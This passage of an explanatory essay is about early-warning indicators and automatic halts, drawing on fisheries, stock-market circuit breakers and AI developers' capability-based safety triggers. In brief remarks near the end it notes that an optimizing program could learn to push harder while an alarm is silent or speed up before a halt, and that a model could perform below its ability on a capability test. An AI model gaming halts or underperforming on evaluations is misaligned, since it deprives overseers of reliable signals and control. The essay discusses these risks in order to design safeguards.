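Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, also connect model collapse to a critical point, but they consider that point the healthy state, where signals passing through a network's layers neither die out nor grow out of control. Among 80 image-recognition models, those closer to the critical point were more accurate. In their account, model collapse is a move away from this point, so an early warning indicator from ecology, designed to detect an approaching critical point, would be triggered as the network improved.

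### Indicators for a whole society

In *Two types of AI existential risk: decisive and accumulative* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the idea of lost resilience to society. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. Acting in time to prevent such a collapse would require indicators of society-wide resilience.

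Early warning indicators need a lot of data. At 50 observations per window, a monthly survey of public trust would take more than four years to fill one window, and a quarterly survey would take more than 12. AI systems change much faster than that. They also spread to most countries at about the same time, which leaves few places that could serve as a control, as the unfertilized lake did. Training a program like the one used on r/place would also be difficult, because that program learned from thousands of pictures and very few comparable societies have collapsed under detailed observation.

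Recovery times are a more practical place to start. Power cuts, payment failures and hospital computer outages happen often, and each has a clear beginning and end. Governments could record how long services take to recover, along with the size and cause of each failure. If recovery from similar failures took longer every year, that would be evidence that the services were becoming less resilient, even if nobody knew how close they were to a threshold.

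## Setting the trigger and choosing what it halts

An operator with a good estimate of the chance of collapse still has to decide how high that chance must be to justify the disruption of a halt. That threshold depends on what the halt stops, and a short pause needs much weaker evidence than a long shutdown.

### The probability that justifies a halt

Let p be the probability that a transition is approaching, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of halting, and e the chance that the halt prevents the transition. Carrying on costs pL on average. Halting costs C, plus p(1 − e)L for the times when it fails. A halt is therefore worthwhile when

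C + p(1 − e)L < pL, or p > C/(eL)

Weather forecasters use the same rule for precautions that always work (e = 1). *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives it as taking precautions whenever pL exceeds C.

Suppose losing a fish stock would cost 50 years of profit, and the managers can choose among three actions. The costs and success rates are invented.

| Action | Cost, in years of profit | Chance of preventing collapse | Better than nothing if p is above | Best of the three if p is |
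|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fishing for a month | 0.083 | 30% | 0.6% | 0.6% to 2.8% |
| Cut the quota by a quarter for two years | 0.5 | 60% | 1.7% | 2.8% to 30% |
| Close the fishery for five years | 5 | 90% | 11% | above 30% |

The last column compares each action with the next milder one. Closing the fishery costs 4.5 more years of profit than cutting the quota and prevents an additional 30 percent of collapses, so it is the better choice only when the probability of collapse is above 4.5/(0.3 × 50), or 30 percent.

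In the earlier false alarm example, the alarm raised the estimated chance of a transition from 2 to 14 percent. At 14 percent, closing the fishery is better than doing nothing, but cutting the quota is better still. A second alarm, with errors independent of the first's, would raise the estimate to 57 percent and justify the closure.

A 2 percent chance of a transition justifies the month's pause before the managers take the alarm into account. Du Plessis and colleagues describe the extreme case, an action with no downside, which needs no warning. When a pause has little downside, the alarm is mainly useful for showing when the managers can skip the pause. Here, if the alarm doesn't sound, the chance of a transition falls to just under 0.5 percent, slightly below the 0.6 percent that would justify a pause.

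### A separate cut-off for each action

The three actions also call for different cut-offs on the same indicator. The earlier table of variance cut-offs gave the chance of an alarm for a stock at c = 1 and at c = 2. If 2 percent of monitoring periods are like c = 2 and need a response, the average gain over doing nothing, in years of profit per 100 periods, is:

| Alarm sounds when the variance is above | Month's pause | Quota cut | Five-year closure |
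|---|---|---|---|
| its starting value | 24 | 31 | −157 |
| 1.2 times its starting value | 23 | 39 | −32 |
| 1.5 times its starting value | 17 | 33 | 32 |
| twice its starting value | 7 | 13 | 17 |

Analysts often choose the cut-off whose point on the ROC curve is closest to the error-free corner. Here that would be 1.2 times the starting value. This cut-off is right for triggering the quota cut, but using it to trigger the closure would be worse than having no alarm. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend a dashboard with different settings for decision-makers who have different options.

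A cut-off fitted to past collapses can also be unstable. Sarlin and von Schweinitz, in *Optimizing policymakers’ loss functions in crisis prediction*, found that cut-offs fitted to past financial crises kept shifting as new data arrived. Cut-offs based only on how policymakers weighed missed crises against false alarms did as well or better on new data. An operator can set this second kind of cut-off before seeing any collapse, provided that the indicator yields a believable probability.

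### Why irreversible losses justify false alarms

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost rule to Aesop's fable. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60 in total, while a wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to 90 percent of his alarms could then be false. For the month's fishing pause, more than 99 percent of alarms could be false.

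Irreversibility matters because it makes L large. If the stock would recover within a year, its collapse might cost one year of profit instead of 50. The month's pause would then be worthwhile only if the probability of collapse were at least 28 percent, and the five-year closure would never be worthwhile. A collapse may also be permanent, unlike an unnecessary closure.

An operator that could be ruined by one very bad outcome has more reason for caution than average losses suggest. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) modelled a hazard that strikes about once in 30 days, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8 percent gave the lowest average loss, but 23 percent gave the lowest extreme losses. Accepting the higher rate raised the share of hazards detected from just under half to about three-quarters.

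Stephenson also shows that rarity has the opposite effect. If only 0.2 percent of periods precede a collapse, the alarm in the fishery example raises the probability of one to just 1.6 percent. That still justifies the month's pause but neither of the stronger actions, so a severe loss doesn't by itself justify a costly halt on weak evidence.

False alarms can also make people less likely to obey later warnings. In one version of Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters issue a warning. The best cut-off is then about 58 percent, even if precautions cost almost nothing. That is close to the 60 percent that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather, although Roulston and Smith acknowledge that nobody knows how compliance depends on false alarms. An automatic system halts the process at every warning, so it can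 use a lower cut-off, but only if staff irritated by false alarms can't quietly switch it off.

### When a silent alarm encourages risk

An alarm can affect decisions even when it doesn't sound. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) models a manager who harvests from a system with an unknown tipping point. An agency computes an indicator that rises as the tipping point gets closer, and sends a warning if the indicator passes a trigger value. The manager sees only whether a warning came, and uses that to revise the estimate of where the tipping point lies before choosing the next harvest.

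Having the alarm makes the manager more cautious at first. If no warning comes, the manager concludes that the tipping point is probably farther away and takes more risk. The total risk of tipping can then be higher than without an alarm.

Suppose harvest pressure is at 2.2, and the managers think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 2.2 to 3. Raising the pressure to 2.5 would have a 38 percent chance of causing a collapse. If they accept a risk of at most 20 percent, they stay at 2.2.

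They now have an alarm that sounds 80 percent of the time when the threshold is below 2.5 and 10 percent of the time when it is higher. If the alarm stays silent, the risk that moving to 2.5 causes a collapse falls to 12 percent, so they go ahead. Their overall risk of collapse, including the cases in which the alarm stops them, is 7.5 percent, which they would have avoided without the alarm.

That may still be a reasonable choice, because they catch more fish whenever the stock survives. According to the University of Augsburg, the model's main result is a trade-off between economic value and safety, and the trigger should be set between the level that maximizes economic value and the level that minimizes risk. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) add in *Early warning systems* that the best design depends on how large the damage could be and how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

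In the model, only the manager's actions can tip the system. Where weather or other people's actions can also tip it, a silent alarm is a weaker reason to go further. Where the harm would be irreversible, operators should keep a fixed cap on the driver, however long the alarm stays silent. They should also be wary of letting an optimizing program see the alarm's status, since it could learn to push harder whenever the alarm is silent.

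### Warnings that groups have to act on

When several parties push the same driver, a warning works only if it leads them all to hold back. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each person received $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

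Some groups knew the threshold exactly. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after round five some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Ten groups played each version.

| What the groups knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 (within 30% of $120) | 40% |
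| Narrowed to $108–$132 (within 10% of $120) | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the difference between 70 and 30 percent could be due to chance. Only 20 percent of the groups with the narrow warning paid in the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although equal shares would have been $22 each.

Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier one-round experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that had less encouraging results. No group avoided the loss when the threshold was between 135 and 165, which is also within 10 percent of the middle value. When the range was 145 to 155, 40 percent of groups avoided it.

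A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a follow-up with 750 people in which some groups learned halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. They had five rounds left, in which a group could add at most 100 tokens. These groups contributed more than groups without a warning. That may help them avoid the threshold they originally expected, but it may not be enough to avoid the new one.

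Few indicators can locate a threshold to within 10 percent. Masuda's variance method usually did so in simulations of the harvest model, but it used 100 measurements at every level of the driver. If several companies run programs that draw on the same resource, an automatic halt that they all accept in advance would spare them from negotiating after the alarm.

### Automatic halts in stock markets

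US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987 and now have the longest record of automatically halting a process that software increasingly runs. These halts respond to price changes that have already happened, rather than to early warnings of the kind ecologists study.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager had started a program to sell E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program tied its selling speed to trading volume and ignored the price, so it sold faster as panicked trading raised the volume. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

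At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilized and began to recover even though the program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return. A pause this short would not help a fish stock, which needs the pressure on it to fall for much longer.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. The company has an interest in that explanation, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

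The market-wide halt did not trigger that day because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9 percent. Individual shares had no common halt, and some briefly traded for a penny. The following month, regulators approved a five-minute halt for any covered share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2012 they approved limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* says they also approved changes to the market-wide halts. These now pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 or 13 percent, and end it for the day at 20 percent.

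When US markets opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, the new system halted trading 1,278 times, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports that about 85 percent of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares or other assets, and that some of these funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

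In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the fund halts to a surge in trading at a time when fewer traders were willing to take the other side. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt. Hundreds of separate triggers can therefore act almost at once when a common shock affects the systems they monitor. The halts can also interfere with each other, because traders who normally correct a fund's price need to trade both the fund and the shares it holds. An operator with many linked processes should simulate a shared shock before giving each process its own trigger.

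### The rush to act before a halt

People who can see a halt coming have a reason to act before it. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a model that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which can push the price faster towards the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looked like an example. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when the main share index fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The index hit both limits on the first day. On the fourth day, the market fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7 percent about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

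Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the rule may not have caused the drop. The two limits were also unusually close together. In March 2020, the US market reached its 7 percent limit on four days but never reached the next limit, at 13 percent.

When fishery managers closed the season as soon as the fleet had caught a total quota, crews raced to catch as much as possible before the closure. By the early 1990s, much of Alaska's halibut fishery was open for only a few 24-hour periods a year. From 1995, each boat had its own quota, which removed the reason to race. A program that learns when a halt is likely could also speed up beforehand, so an operator should both set a halt and limit the program's speed.

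### The dispute over VPIN

Researchers have proposed VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading) as an earlier warning for markets. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume, calculates the difference between estimated buying and selling as a share of each block's volume, and averages this over recent blocks. A high value suggests that traders with better information are all on one side, which could drive away the firms that normally take the other side.

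David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, who developed VPIN, reported that it reached a record high shortly before the flash crash. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found that the peak came after the crash. They also found that VPIN predicted short-term price swings poorly, and that most of its apparent predictive power came from a built-in link with trading intensity. VPIN's developers disputed this analysis, and the two sides disagree partly about how to classify trades as buys or sells.

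The critics reasonably ask for VPIN to be compared with simpler measures. If trading volume works as well, an exchange gains nothing from using the more complicated measure. A record high in VPIN before one famous crash would also be weak evidence without a count of false alarms on ordinary days.

### Limits set on the stock itself

Many fisheries use triggers that reduce fishing gradually as the estimated size of the stock falls. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises European governments, uses two reference levels. Below the upper one, it generally recommends reducing fishing pressure in proportion to the stock. Below the lower one, where the stock may no longer reproduce well, it can recommend no catch. On the US Pacific coast, the "40-10" rule for several bottom-dwelling fish reduces the catch once the stock falls below 40 percent of its unfished size,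 and sets it to zero at 10 percent.

In the harvest model, such a rule can prevent a collapse that a fixed harvest pressure would cause. Suppose managers set c at 2.7, past the threshold, whenever the stock is above 5. Below 5, they reduce c linearly to zero at a stock of 1.

| Rule | Stock settles at | Lasting catch |
|---|---|---|
| c fixed at 2.7 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| c reduced below a stock of 5 | 4.86 | 2.50 |
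| The same, with surveys 60% too high | 2.70 | 1.97 |

The managers don't need to know where the threshold is, and the rule still prevents the worst outcome when the surveys are badly wrong. But the example assumes boats respond at once. It also assumes the stock grows as well as it used to, which was not true of western Baltic cod. Indicators of slowing recovery could show that a limit that was once safe no longer is, though changes in the number of young fish would be more direct evidence.

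### When to restart

A halt also needs a rule for when it ends. Ending it when the alarm stops is dangerous, because a collapsed system can be very stable. In the harvest model, a stock that has collapsed at c = 2.7 recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 0.72 per time unit, almost as fast as the healthy stock at c = 1, which recovers at 0.78. If the disturbances are as strong as before, the variance will return almost to its level in the healthy stock.

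A fixed waiting time is not much better. Suppose the stock has fallen to 1 and the managers stop all fishing. After 1.5 time units it has grown to 3.3. If they then reopen at c = 2.5, the stock collapses again because it is still below the dividing point of 3.69, but if they reopen at c = 2, where the dividing point is 2.00, it recovers fully. The restart rule should specify both how far the system must have recovered and how much pressure the process may put on it afterwards.

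Exchanges have moved in this direction. After the August 2015 halts, the NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed extending a halt until buy and sell orders were no longer badly out of balance.

An operator can also restart in steps, waiting at each one until the indicator's window contains only data from that step. With 50 surveys per window and one survey per time unit, each step in the fishery would take at least 50 time units. Software with fast sensors could complete the same steps much faster. The indicator level required for a restart should be safer than the level that triggers a halt, or the process may keep switching on and off as the indicator moves around a single value.

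### What AI developers use as triggers

The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers mostly use tested capabilities as triggers. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI assesses whether a model could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* have also linked stronger protections to what models can do, and none of the three uses slowing recovery as a trigger.

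These triggers resemble fishery limits more than early warning indicators, because they measure a level and usually require stronger safeguards instead of an immediate stop. This approach is sensible when no one has records of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. But capabilities can grow between tests, so tests must be frequent enough to catch a model before it passes the limit. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Like a fish survey, a test can also be wrong, for instance if a model performs below its ability.

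Developers can pause without any trigger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Under the cost rule, a pause can be worthwhile without an alarm if the loss it causes is small compared with the loss it might prevent.
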